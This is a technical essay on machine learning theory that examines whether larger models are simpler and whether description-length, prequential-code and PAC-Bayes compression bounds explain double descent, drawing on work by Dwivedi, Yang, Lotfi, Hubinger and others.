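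So the parameter count is a poor guide to the complexity of a fitted model, but this doesn't mean that larger models are simpler. For random forests, whether they are depends on the definition of complexity, because adding trees lowers Curth and colleagues' measure and raises Allerbo and Schön's. The evidence that larger models are simpler is stronger for neural networks, where effective dimensionality, effective parameters at test inputs and FC all fell in the second descent, in different experiments. However, the PAC-Bayes flatness measure rose with width on clean labels, so the choice of measure matters for neural networks too.

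Effective dimensionality is arguably the measure most independent of the double descent curve, since it is decades older and needs only training data. Curth and colleagues also began with an old measure, but they computed it at test inputs. When computed at training inputs, it stays flat beyond the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues designed effective model complexity (EMC) to unify the curves they had found.

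The step from simplicity to low test error has the weakest support. Of the five measures, only the norm-based VC dimension appears in a proved bound, and the version that matches the experiments uses adjusted constants and assumes a condition that the inputs don't meet. Complexity measured in bits doesn't have this gap, because code length is the penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound.

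## Description length of the data and of the trained model

The penalty in a compression bound is the number of bits used to describe the model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which grew out of Jorma Rissanen's work in the 1970s, is to choose the model that minimises the total of those bits and the bits needed to describe the training labels once the model is known. An interpolating model predicts every training label, so nearly all of its total describes the model. A simpler model that gets some labels wrong can have a smaller total.

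### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the images. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model θ, which takes L(θ) bits in a code fixed in advance, and then transmits the labels using the probabilities Q_θ that the model gives them. The total length is

L(θ) + log₂ 1/Q_θ(labels | images)

and the sender picks the θ that makes it smallest. If a model makes firm predictions instead of giving probabilities, the second part can be a list of its errors.

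Suppose 1,000 images have yes-or-no labels, 100 of which, chosen at random, are wrong, and a 50-bit rule gives the correct label for every image. There are about 2^464 ways to choose 100 images out of 1,000, so it takes about 464 bits to specify which labels are wrong, plus 10 bits to specify how many.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
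| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The rule | 50 | 474 | 524 |
| The rule with a compact list of exceptions built in | 524 | 0 | 524 |
| The rule with exceptions listed by number, 10 bits each | 1,060 | 0 | 1,060 |

The last two models interpolate. The first of them has the same total length as the plain rule, because moving the list of errors into the model doesn't make the list any shorter. Random errors take at least their entropy to describe, on average, wherever they are stored. A model that stores them less compactly has a longer total, and neural networks probably do this. Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, while a parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits.

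With noisy labels, the shortest total description may not come from an interpolating model. With clean labels, the 50-bit rule itself interpolates, so there is no conflict between interpolating and minimising description length. Models with equal total description lengths can also have different test errors. On new data with the same noise, the rule alone is wrong 10% of the time, while the shortest interpolating program in Manoj and Srebro's analysis is wrong about 18% of the time.

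### Prequential codes

To use a two-part code with a neural network, one has to decide how to round and encode millions of weights, and the total depends heavily on that decision. A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids the problem because the sender never transmits any weights. Sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the random seed and the training procedure, and split the labels into blocks. Both of them train the network on the blocks sent so far, and the sender encodes the next block using that network's predictions. The code length is

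L_preq = Σ log₂ 1/Q(label | image)

where Q for each label comes from the network trained on the earlier blocks. Here is a made-up case with 800 images in ten classes:

| Labels | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (uniform guess) | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | the first 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 201–400 | the first 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | the first 400 | 1.0 | 400 |

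The total is 1,232 bits, compared with 2,658 for sending the labels without a network.

A prequential code length is a sum of test losses over a series of growing training sets, because the network that encodes each label has not been trained on it. Fitting the training labels exactly does not in itself shorten the code. Early stopping or weight decay shortens it whenever it improves predictions on the next block. Overconfident networks, such as those Cheng and Spiegel trained on random labels, produce very long codes.

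For least-norm regression, we can calculate whether the code length also shows double descent. Suppose we have 100 examples with isotropic Gaussian features and labels that are pure noise of variance 1. We encode the first 25 labels without a model, the next 25 with a model trained on the first 25, and the last 50 with a model trained on the first 50. If the code for each label is a Gaussian of variance 1 around the prediction, each unit of excess squared error adds half a nat to the code length.

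| Features p | Excess error after training on all 100 | Extra code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 15 |
| 52 | 1.11 | 1,262 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 37 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 25 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.6 |

The code length has a peak and a second fall, but the peak is at about 50 features because the last model used for encoding was trained on only 50 examples. At 110 features, where test error is near its worst, the code length is already low. Smaller blocks don't fix this. If the sender encoded one label at a time, the expected length would be infinite for every model with up to 100 features, since each would pass through its interpolation threshold as the training set grew. The prequential code length therefore reflects double descent, but the position of its peak depends partly on the choice of blocks.

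### A complexity measure built from ridge regression

Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, look for a description length that still makes sense when there are more features than examples. The standard MDL choice, the normalised maximum likelihood code, gives each possible set of labels a probability proportional to how well the best-fitting model explains it. With more features than examples, every possible set of labels has a weight vector that fits it perfectly, so the probabilities cannot be made to add up to 1 when the labels are real-valued.

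Their remedy is to multiply each model's fit by a factor that shrinks as its weights grow, which turns the best-fitting model into a ridge regression solution. Every choice of ridge penalties then gives a valid code. They allow a separate penalty for each eigenvector of XᵀX, and choose the penalties whose code comes closest, on average, to the ideal code that knows the true weights and the noise level. The number of extra bits compared with the ideal code is called the redundancy. Their measure, MDL-COMP, is the redundancy plus the bits needed to encode the penalties, divided by n. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, it equals

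(1/2n) Σ log(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²)

where ρᵢ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, wᵢ is the component of the true weight vector along the i-th eigenvector, and the sum has min(n, p) terms.

For isotropic Gaussian features, Dwivedi and colleagues find that this grows linearly in p below the threshold and only like log p above it. The formula largely explains why, since each new feature adds a term to the sum below the threshold, while above it the number of terms stays at n and only their size changes. Each eigenvalue is then close to p, so the total is about ½ log p plus a constant, and multiplying the number of features by ten adds about 1.15 nats per example.

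Even this slow growth comes from the code for the penalties. The redundancy alone is

(1/2n) Σ log(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²)

and well above the threshold it is roughly constant, since ρᵢ grows like p while wᵢ² shrinks like 1/p. But neither part falls. By this measure, larger models stop getting much more complex, and they never become simpler.

Dwivedi and colleagues also conclude that plotting test error against MDL-COMP instead of the parameter count p leaves the second descent in place, because MDL-COMP always rises with p and the change only stretches the horizontal axis. They suggest that double descent is due to the estimator. In their simulations, the test error of ordinary least squares peaks at the interpolation threshold, whereas that of tuned ridge regression follows a U-shaped curve with its minimum at the true number of relevant features.

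MDL-COMP depends on the features, the true weights and the noise, and it assumes the best ridge penalties. It has the same value whether one fits the data by ridge regression or by least-norm interpolation, so it could not have shown a peak that occurs only with interpolation. Dwivedi and colleagues connect the redundancy to prediction error, but for new labels at the training inputs, and Curth and colleagues proved that no second descent occurs in that setting.

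For use on real data, where the true weights are unknown, they propose choosing a single ridge penalty λ to minimise

(1/n) [ ‖Xw − y‖²/2σ² + λ‖w‖²/2σ² + ½ Σ log(1 + ρᵢ/λ) ]

where w is the ridge solution for that λ. This is also the code length of a Bayesian mixture over weight vectors, up to a constant. As λ approaches zero, the fit becomes exact and the last term grows without limit, so the shortest description never belongs to the interpolating solution.

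A case with far more features than examples and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1 shows how large the effect is. All the eigenvalues are then close to p, and the expression is about 1/u + ½ ln u nats per example, with u = 1 + p/λ. An enormous penalty, which amounts to using no model, gives 1 nat. The minimum is 0.85 nats at λ = p, which also minimises test error according to the result of Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues. At λ = p/100, much closer to interpolation, the length is 2.3 nats.

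In simulations with 100 examples and between 10 and 1,000 features, this criterion chose models with about the same test error as those chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, and test error did not peak. On 19 tabular datasets, it tended to beat cross-validation when data were scarcest and roughly matched it otherwise. These results are good evidence that description length can be used to choose how closely to fit the data. However, they support the MDL principle using models that don't interpolate, so they don't explain why an interpolating model improves as it grows.

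### Prequential regret

*The description length of deep learning models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed that prequential codes can compress labels well with deep networks. By the end of a prequential transmission, the receiver has the labels and can train the final network, so Blier and Ollivier argued that the total code length must include the description length of the network. This argument is plausible but vague, because every bit sent encodes a label and none is set aside for weights.

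Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to make the idea precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They define the regret as the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network, which has trained on all of them. If the final network in the 800-image example encodes all the training labels in 40 bits, the regret is 1,232 − 40 = 1,192 bits.

Their main theorem concerns how the trained weights vary when the images stay fixed and nature redraws the labels. Under a condition described below,

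average regret ≥ I(weights; labels | images) + average KL(P‖Q_preq)

The first term on the right is the information the weights carry about the labels, given the images. The second is the KL divergence between the true label distribution, P, and the distribution given by the successive predictions, Q_preq. If training is deterministic, the first term equals the entropy of the trained weights, which is their average length in the best code for networks trained on those images.

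The condition is that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could give them by inferring them from the weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when many sets of labels lead to the same weights. They say it fails for underfitted networks and under strong memorisation, when the weights almost identify the labels. They cannot check it directly for real networks.

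Strong memorisation is the relevant case for double descent. If training always ends with every label fitted, anyone with the images and the weights can recover the labels with certainty from the network's predictions. The condition then requires the network itself to give those labels a probability of exactly 1, which a classifier with ordinary softmax outputs and finite weights never does.

A weaker result still holds for these networks without the condition. By the same reasoning as Shannon's source coding theorem, the average prequential code length is exactly the entropy of the labels given the images plus the KL term. The regret is smaller than this code length only by the tiny final training loss. But the information in the weights is then the whole label entropy, which is 0.867 nats per label at every width in the earlier CIFAR-10 example with 20% of labels replaced. If the regret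 falls as interpolating networks get wider, the reason must be better predictions on the next block, since the part that describes the model is constant.

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but it never excludes an error of 100% on the test examples, however small the regret is. They split m + n labelled examples at random into m for training and n for testing. A receiver can decode the weights only by knowing which examples were used in training, so the description must also specify which of the C(m+n, m) possible splits was used. This limits the description's prior weight to at most 1/C(m+n, m), and a bound of this type can exclude only outcomes that are less likely than that weight. If a model makes no training errors but gets all n test examples wrong, the chance of a random split producing this outcome is exactly 1/C(m+n, m), so the bound can't exclude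 it. The same holds when there are some training errors, and the version of the theorem for randomised training has the same problem.

The case for regret therefore rests on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. In 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlations for regret were again 0.9 or more.

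These correlations are high partly because the two quantities are defined similarly. Regret per example is the average loss on unseen blocks minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is the test loss minus the final training loss. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the last of up to 40 blocks had about 1,800 images, and the network that encoded it had trained on the other 13,200, which is close to an ordinary held-out test. Like cross-validation, regret is still useful to someone who has no test data to spare, but its correlation with the gap is little evidence of whether simplicity causes good generalisation.

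The experiments also don't vary network width across the double descent peak. The 540 networks cover 27 settings (three depths, three levels of weight decay and three batch sizes), with 20 repeats of each, and the correlations leave out networks with training accuracy of 85% or less. On CIFAR-100, 84 of the 99 runs vary the weight decay or dropout of a single 34-layer network, and most of the rest vary depth. None of the runs adds label noise. A quantity that ranks these networks well might also roughly follow the double descent curve, as the linear example suggests, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

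### Hubinger's argument that larger models can be simpler

In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) also argued, informally, that larger trained models have shorter descriptions, and that this follows almost directly from double descent. Beyond the threshold, large and small models fit the training data equally well, so the better test error of the large ones must come from the inductive biases of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. These biases are tendencies to prefer some fitting models over others. If SGD's bias is approximately towards simplicity, the larger interpolating models are simpler than the smaller ones.

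Hubinger argued that inductive biases still matter as machine learning scales up, because all further improvement past the interpolation threshold comes from the implicit prior. This was a reply to the idea that such biases stop mattering with scale, as in Bayesian statistics, where enough data outweighs the prior. Hubinger cared about this because of mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger regards such models as compact, so a bias towards simplicity might favour them.

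Rohin Shah argued in a comment on the post that larger models are more complex, so if double descent implies otherwise, something odd is going on with double descent. Shah accepted that the effect is real in some situations, but not that it occurs in most realistic ones. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far more data than they could fit, in which case the behaviour of interpolating models would matter little to the safety argument.

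The commenter samsamoa objected that early stopping removes double descent. Hubinger agreed that this made sense, but thought double descent still showed that bigger models have better inductive biases. samsamoa then rejected a sharp change at the threshold, and suggested that a larger family of models and a better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly over the whole range of sizes. On that view, the claim about inductive biases no longer depends on a second descent, but it loses some of its original evidence, because below the threshold a larger model may do better simply by fitting the data better.

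#### What "simple" means

John Maxwell objected that people use "simple" to mean two different things, smoothness and short description length. A random walk with small steps changes gradually but takes many bits to describe, while a tall square wave has sudden jumps but a very short description. Maxwell argued that penalising the squared weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and that rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. So SGD could favour smooth functions without favouring short programs. Joe Carlsmith, writing later about whether training could produce scheming AI systems, also says that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it.

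I find this objection mostly right. Maxwell knew of no argument connecting smoothness with description length, but there is one under a Gaussian prior. In the least-norm example, a smaller norm meant a shorter description under the scaled prior, but not when every weight had a prior variance of 1.

Hubinger suspected that larger networks have lower "essential complexity" but, because their weights contain a lot of noise, did not claim that their literal Kolmogorov complexity is lower. A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* later suggested cross-entropy as a match for this idea. On that reading, one would add up the prior probability of all weight settings that behave alike, as PAC-Bayes bounds do when they add no penalty for choosing among interchangeable models.

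The noise may also matter less than Hubinger thought. If training is a deterministic program with a pseudo-random seed, anyone with the training images can rebuild the network from the program, the seed, the width and the labels. For CIFAR-10, the labels take at most 20.3 kilobytes and the width takes a few bytes. With 20% of the labels replaced, an interpolating network needs at least 7.6 kilobytes on average. Given the images, then, the Kolmogorov complexity of these networks stays between about 7.6 kilobytes and 20.3 plus the length of the program, however wide they are. It could fall with width inside that range, but nothing forces it to. (This doesn't produce a useful bound on test error, for the same reason as before: the recipe only works for someone who knows which images were in the training set.)

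#### Why the bias would only help after the threshold

Shah raised a different puzzle in the Alignment Newsletter, asking why whatever makes SGD choose good models doesn't prevent the peak, since it should operate throughout training and at every model size. Shah tentatively answered that a preference for simple models can operate only if there are directions in weight space along which the training error doesn't change. On this account, the data leave no such directions at the threshold, but larger models have new ones. Shah thought this could explain double descent over model size but not over training time.

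Linear regression supports this answer. At p = n there is only one interpolating solution, so a preference for small norms can help only if the model is allowed some training error, as in ridge regression. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a similar informal account of deep networks, but wrote that they did not yet understand why SGD finds the good models.

Hubinger also offered a Bayesian version. Suppose the set of available hypotheses keeps growing, and at each step we select the one with the highest posterior probability. At first the likelihood improves, until the hypotheses begin to fit noise. After the threshold the likelihood can't improve further, so we select hypotheses with higher prior probability. Hubinger called these stages a "likelihood descent" and a "prior descent".

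Shah replied that the prior counts from the beginning in this procedure and may rule out hypotheses that memorise noise, in which case a Bayesian learner would never reach a perfect fit. A second descent would then occur mostly because the earlier, smaller sets lacked the best hypothesis. Hubinger agreed with the last point and added that ordinary training probably gives its implicit prior too little weight compared with fitting the data. That would account for the peak, but Shah said that this underweighting would itself need explaining.

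#### From better generalisation to simplicity

The weakest step is the inference that a model with better test error is simpler. Matthew Barnett asked Hubinger whether a person's concept of a dog is really simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger narrowed the claim to models trained on the same data, but held that double descent "definitely" shows that the larger interpolating models are simpler in that case. In a footnote, Hubinger defends the inference with Occam's razor, arguing that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalises better, that one must be simpler. But if better generalisation is what makes a model count as simpler, simplicity can't explain why it generalises better. Wilson's position paper also appeals to a soft preference for simpler solutions, but it bases its case on bounds that define complexity independently of generalisation.

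The inference can fail when the definition is independent. In the CIFAR-10 example with 20% of labels replaced, an interpolating network that is almost always right on clean test labels needs a longer description than the shortest one that repeats the noise. In the least-norm example with a strong signal, the KL divergence fell while the error rose as the number of features increased from 200 to 1,000.

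Larger interpolating models can still be simpler, as they are in the noise-only regression example under the scaled prior. Double descent alone doesn't show whether this is also true of neural networks. Testing that requires compressing trained networks of different widths and comparing their compressed sizes.

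## PAC-Bayes compression bounds computed at different model sizes

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues compressed image networks of many widths, computed a PAC-Bayes bound from each compressed file, and reported two relevant results in their appendices. In the first, the bound rises and falls with width much as test error does. In the second, wider networks take slightly more bits to store, and the bound slowly gets worse. Wilson's claim that PAC-Bayes bounds can track double descent is based on the first result.

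### The first non-vacuous bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks in the ordinary way on a two-class version of MNIST and placed a Gaussian posterior around the learned weights. They then ran gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound to adjust the mean and variance for each weight. A larger variance usually lowers the KL divergence, but too large a variance raises training error. The resulting bounds on error were 16–22% across a variety of architectures, while error on held-out data was about 3%. The bounds apply to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction.

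Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard compression tools. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small image network, and rounded the rest to a few shared values. They also subtracted some bits from the compressed size because small random changes to the remaining weights hardly affected the predictions. This brought the size to 6.23 kilobytes and gave an error bound of 46% on MNIST. A compressed network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, took 350 kilobytes and had an error bound of 96.5%, the first non-vacuous bound for that dataset.

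Zhou and colleagues also compressed 56-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of label noise. Pruning half the weights had almost no effect on the training accuracy of any of these networks, even when the labels were completely random. With more pruning, the networks trained on noisier labels lost accuracy faster. A compression account predicts this effect of noise, but the experiment used a single architecture and so didn't test the effect of width.

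### How Lotfi and colleagues compress a network

Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller files by making the network easy to compress from the start of training. They write its D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the file only needs to contain w. The convolutional network behind their best CIFAR-10 bound has about 63,000 weights, but d is only 3,500. A full matrix P would have 220 million entries, and for a large network it would be impossible to store, so they build it from products of much smaller random matrices.

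Next, they round each entry of w to one of a few shared values, seven in the CIFAR-10 case. They then train both the entries and the shared values for thirty more epochs, which recovers some of the accuracy lost in rounding. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would normally give gradient descent nothing to work with. They therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step changed nothing.

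An arithmetic code then writes out the rounded entries and spends fewer bits on the values that occur more often. For L shared values, the file takes at most about

d × H(p) + L × (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the frequencies of the shared values. The middle term stores the values and their frequencies. With d = 3,500 and L = 7, the total is at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, which matches the size they report. Searching over settings such as d and L adds very little. If they try eight combinations, recording the best one takes three bits.

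The prior gives a network with an ℓ-bit file a weight of roughly 2^(−ℓ), with a small correction for encoding the file's length. The posterior puts all its probability on the compressed network. The KL divergence is then about 7,000 nats, or 0.14 nats for each of the 50,000 training images.

Finally, they put this number and the compressed network's training error R̂ into a PAC-Bayes bound due to Olivier Catoni. Leaving out some small terms, the bound on test error is the lowest value, over all γ > 0, of

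(1 − exp(−γR̂ − KL/n)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

For a network with no training errors, Catoni's bound is tightest as γ goes to infinity, where it reduces to the earlier 1 − exp(−KL/n). It is much tighter than the square-root bound when KL/n is large.

### The best bounds belong to networks that do not interpolate

The resulting bound for CIFAR-10 is 58.2%, compared with about 90% for the best previous bound with a prior fixed in advance. The improvement comes largely from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with ordinary pruning, the file grew from 1.2 to 57.8 kilobytes and the bound rose to 100%.

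However, a 1.2-kilobyte file that fit the training data perfectly would give a bound of 13%, not 58.2%. The difference has to come from training errors, and we can estimate how many there were by solving Catoni's formula for R̂.

| Dataset | Compressed size (KB) | Bound on test error | Training error implied by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6% | about 4% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 | 32.8% | about 16% |
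| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2% | about 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6% | about 62% |

The compressed CIFAR-10 network therefore gets about a third of its training images wrong. A larger d would let it fit more of them, but the extra bits would loosen the bound more than the better fit would tighten it. So the tightest data-independent bound in this work is for a model far below its interpolation threshold, whereas double descent concerns models above it. The bound also doesn't cover an ordinary network trained without compression. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the compressed network's error can be used to bound the uncompressed network's error.

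The much lower figure of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 comes from a data-dependent prior and amounts to measuring error on held-out images. The same is true for all six datasets where Lotfi and colleagues tried such priors, since the best result always came from d = 0. Unlike a data-dependent bound, a data-independent one also provides a way to compress the training labels without loss. The data-independent figure of 58.2% is therefore the relevant one for understanding generalisation.

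Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet is an intermediate case. It gives a CIFAR-10 bound of 35.1%, even though the pretrained network is much larger than the small convolutional one. The prior is valid because it doesn't use the CIFAR-10 labels, but the bound explains only the fine-tuning, not what the network learned from ImageNet.

The data-independent bounds change with factors that affect generalisation. When both have about 500,000 weights, a convolutional network gets a lower bound on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected one. Shuffling the pixels eliminates this advantage because it removes the spatial structure that convolutions exploit. Building rotational symmetry into a network lowers the bound on rotated digits but not on upright ones.

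Another comparison by Lotfi and colleagues is relevant to Hubinger's argument that SGD's biases produce the second descent. They trained some networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, so it lacks SGD's randomness. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 75.3%, compared with 74.7% for SGD. SGD's randomness therefore seems to matter little for compressibility, although both methods could share some other bias towards simple models.

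### A bound that rises and falls with width

For the double-descent experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, varying the base width (the number of channels in the first block) from about 5 to 20. As the width increased, test error fell, rose and fell again, staying between roughly 20% and 40%. They computed bounds with d = 35,000 at every width and took the best bound available at each. The bound also got worse and then better, but it stayed between about 85% and 90%.

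Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so these bounds are barely non-vacuous. They apply to test labels as noisy as the training labels, but converting them to clean labels changes them by at most about one percentage point. Lotfi and colleagues write in the main text that the bounds are "tight enough to predict the double descent phenomenon", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of at least 45 points between bound and test error. In the appendix, they write more carefully that the effect appears "under select conditions". The effect is probably not just noise, since repeating the bound computation ten times moved the results by about half a percentage point on average, and they report that the pattern appears consistently when they hold d fixed.

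By a rough calculation, 35,000 numbers coded with seven shared values take up to 98,000 bits (12 kilobytes), or 1.36 nats per training image. That length alone gives a bound of 74%, even with no training errors. With this code, a bound of 85% would correspond to a training error of about 11%, and 90% to about 20%. But the search for the best bound may also have included codes with 30 or 50 shared values. At 4 to 5 bits per number, a network that fits the training data perfectly would have the same range of bounds, so the plot doesn't show whether these compressed networks interpolate.

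It also doesn't show why the bound falls. In this method, the length of the file depends on d and the shared values, and hardly at all on width. Since d was the same throughout, a wider network could only have a shorter file if it used fewer shared values or used them less evenly. Alternatively, 35,000 random directions may give a better fit in a larger network, which would lower the training error. Lower training error is the usual reason for the first descent. Supporting a compression account of the second descent would require showing that the file shrinks while training error stays near zero, and Lotfi and colleagues don't report file length and training error separately.

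The two curves also describe different networks. The test errors come from ResNets trained normally, with all their weights free to change, while the bounds come from networks confined to a 35,000-dimensional subspace and then rounded. A ResNet-18 has about 70,000 weights at width 5 and about 1.1 million at width 20, so the subspace has half as many dimensions as the smallest network has weights, but only 3% as many as the largest. It is unknown whether the compressed networks show double descent in their test error.

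Fixing d at 35,000 also matters, because a smaller subspace would probably give a better bound. If the compressed network behind the 58.2% result had learned equally well from noisy labels and fitted none of the noise, its error on the noisy training labels would be about 44% and its bound about 69%. That network could not have interpolated, because fitting the noisy labels exactly takes at least 7.6 kilobytes on average, six times the size of its file. Choosing the best d at each width might therefore remove the second descent from the plot by selecting networks that do not fit the noise.

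### The same method over a larger range of widths

The other appendix does use the best d at each width. It uses the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without added noise, with widths from 4 to 192 (about 4,000 to 9 million weights).

| | Noisy labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | small convolutional network |
| Width | about 5 to 20 | 4 to 192 |
| Subspace dimension d | 35,000 throughout | best of several at each width |
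| Bound on test error | about 85–90% | about 56–62% |
| Change with width | worsens, then improves | best at width 16, then slowly worsens |

The best bound is at width 16, where the network has slightly more weights than there are training images. Wider networks compress by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grows slowly, so the bound gets worse. Lotfi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since larger networks usually generalise better. They expect the same result if the double-descent experiment is extended to wider networks. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the second descent continues up to width 64, the width of a standard ResNet-18. The bound would therefore probably get worse over much of the second descent, while test error falls.

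The bound on CIFAR-10 is also looser for the larger architecture, at 74.7% for ResNet-18 compared with 58.2% for the small convolutional network. Lotfi and colleagues say they chose the small network because it gives better bounds.

The best value of d was between 2,000 and 5,000 at every width, so the file stayed within a few kilobytes while the number of weights grew about two-thousandfold. The bound changed by only a few percentage points. This is good evidence that a network with millions of weights can have a short description, and therefore that its size alone is no reason to expect overfitting. But a nearly flat bound doesn't explain the second descent, which would require the bound to fall as width increases.

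Lotfi and colleagues also computed the total description length from the previous section, adding the bits needed to correct the compressed network's predictions to the bits in its file. The best total was 8.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.3 for the raw labels. Larger networks did better on this total than on the bound. One likely reason is that the total falls when correct predictions become more confident, while the bound measures predictions only by how many are wrong.

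Lotfi and colleagues doubt that they are close to the theoretical limit, and a better compression method might find that wider networks have shorter descriptions after all. A random subspace is a crude way to look for simplicity, because it can miss any structure outside it. The result counts against the claim that existing bounds explain the second descent, but it is only weak evidence about whether larger networks are simpler.

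### Whether PAC-Bayes bounds characterise double descent

According to Wilson, larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but "can be more compressible". Wilson also says more generally that larger models take less total memory to store after training than smaller ones. In the clean-label experiment, however, larger models had a larger total compressed size, and the noisy-label experiment doesn't separate compressibility from training error. Wilson cites the same 2022 paper for bounds that get tighter as the number of parameters grows, but the paper reports this only over a limited range of widths and with d held fixed.

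PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore track double descent in a narrow sense, since a valid bound has roughly the right shape over part of the curve. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that these bounds formally characterise double descent, because none of the computed bounds is well below the error of guessing for a network known to interpolate, and none has a complexity term known to fall through the second descent.

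Wilson's own explanation of the second descent is that, as a network gets larger, the flat regions that fit the data take up a larger share of the volume of weight space, so training is more likely to end up in one. In support, Wilson cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised competitively with ones trained by SGD.

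This could in principle become a PAC-Bayes argument. If the posterior is the prior restricted to interpolating models, the KL divergence and the bound both fall as those models' share of the prior probability grows. But the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues don't measure this share. They put all the posterior probability on a single compressed network, so they miss the reduction in KL divergence that PAC-Bayes allows when the posterior is spread over many interchangeable networks. Zhou and colleagues recovered some of that reduction by adding noise to the weights, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the same correction doesn't carry over to their variable-length code. Estimating the prior probability of fitting the training labels at each width would test Wilson's explanation much more directly, although for real networks this probability is extremely small and hard to estimate.

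Cheng and Spiegel also start from compression, but they attribute much of the peak to a different source, the gap between a single trained model and a Bayesian average over models. This gap is one term in their upper bound on excess test loss. Another term, batch regret, is the lowest worst-case extra loss on the next example that any predictor can achieve without being told which model in the class produced the data. Batch regret can never fall as the class grows, because a larger class only adds models that could have produced the data.

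In a small example with 64 data points, they calculate these terms exactly. A histogram model divides the interval from 0 to 1 into d bins and estimates a probability for each. With at least four bins, the model can represent the true probabilities. Beyond that point, batch regret keeps rising with d, while the gap rises to a peak and then falls. The example shows that a compression-based analysis can produce a second descent without larger models becoming simpler. It doesn't refute Wilson, because batch regret describes the whole model class and Wilson's argument concerns the particular model that training finds.

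### Language-model bounds that improve with size

Wilson's case also draws on bounds for language models, some of which get tighter as the models grow. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first of these bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Language models are usually scored by log loss, the number of bits needed to encode each token, which has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They trained versions of GPT-2 in a low-dimensional subspace, on a fixed collection of web documents.

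| Parameters | Bound on bits per token | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99% | 58.40% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69% | 58.49% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17% | 59.25% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% | 58.89% |

Top-100 error is the share of tokens that are not among the model's hundred most likely guesses. Random guessing would take 15.62 bits per token. The smallest model has the worst bound in bits per token, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, but the best bound on top-100 error. Neither column rises or falls steadily with model size. Lotfi's team tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so better tuning might lower the bounds for the others.

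A broader comparison varied both model size and the degree of compression. Smaller models gave the best bounds on classification error, models of intermediate size gave the best bounds in bits per token, and much larger models gave the best total compression of the training text. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, where the shortest description length also came from larger networks than the best error bound did.

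These models were far from interpolating their training data. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often produced ungrammatical text. Language models are also typically trained on each document at most once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) derives bounds that count individual tokens as data points instead of whole documents. There are far more tokens than documents, so a model can have a much longer description before its bound becomes vacuous. Milder compression is therefore enough, and the paper reports non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice and which writes good text. LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion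 parameters but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so it is also well short of its interpolation threshold.

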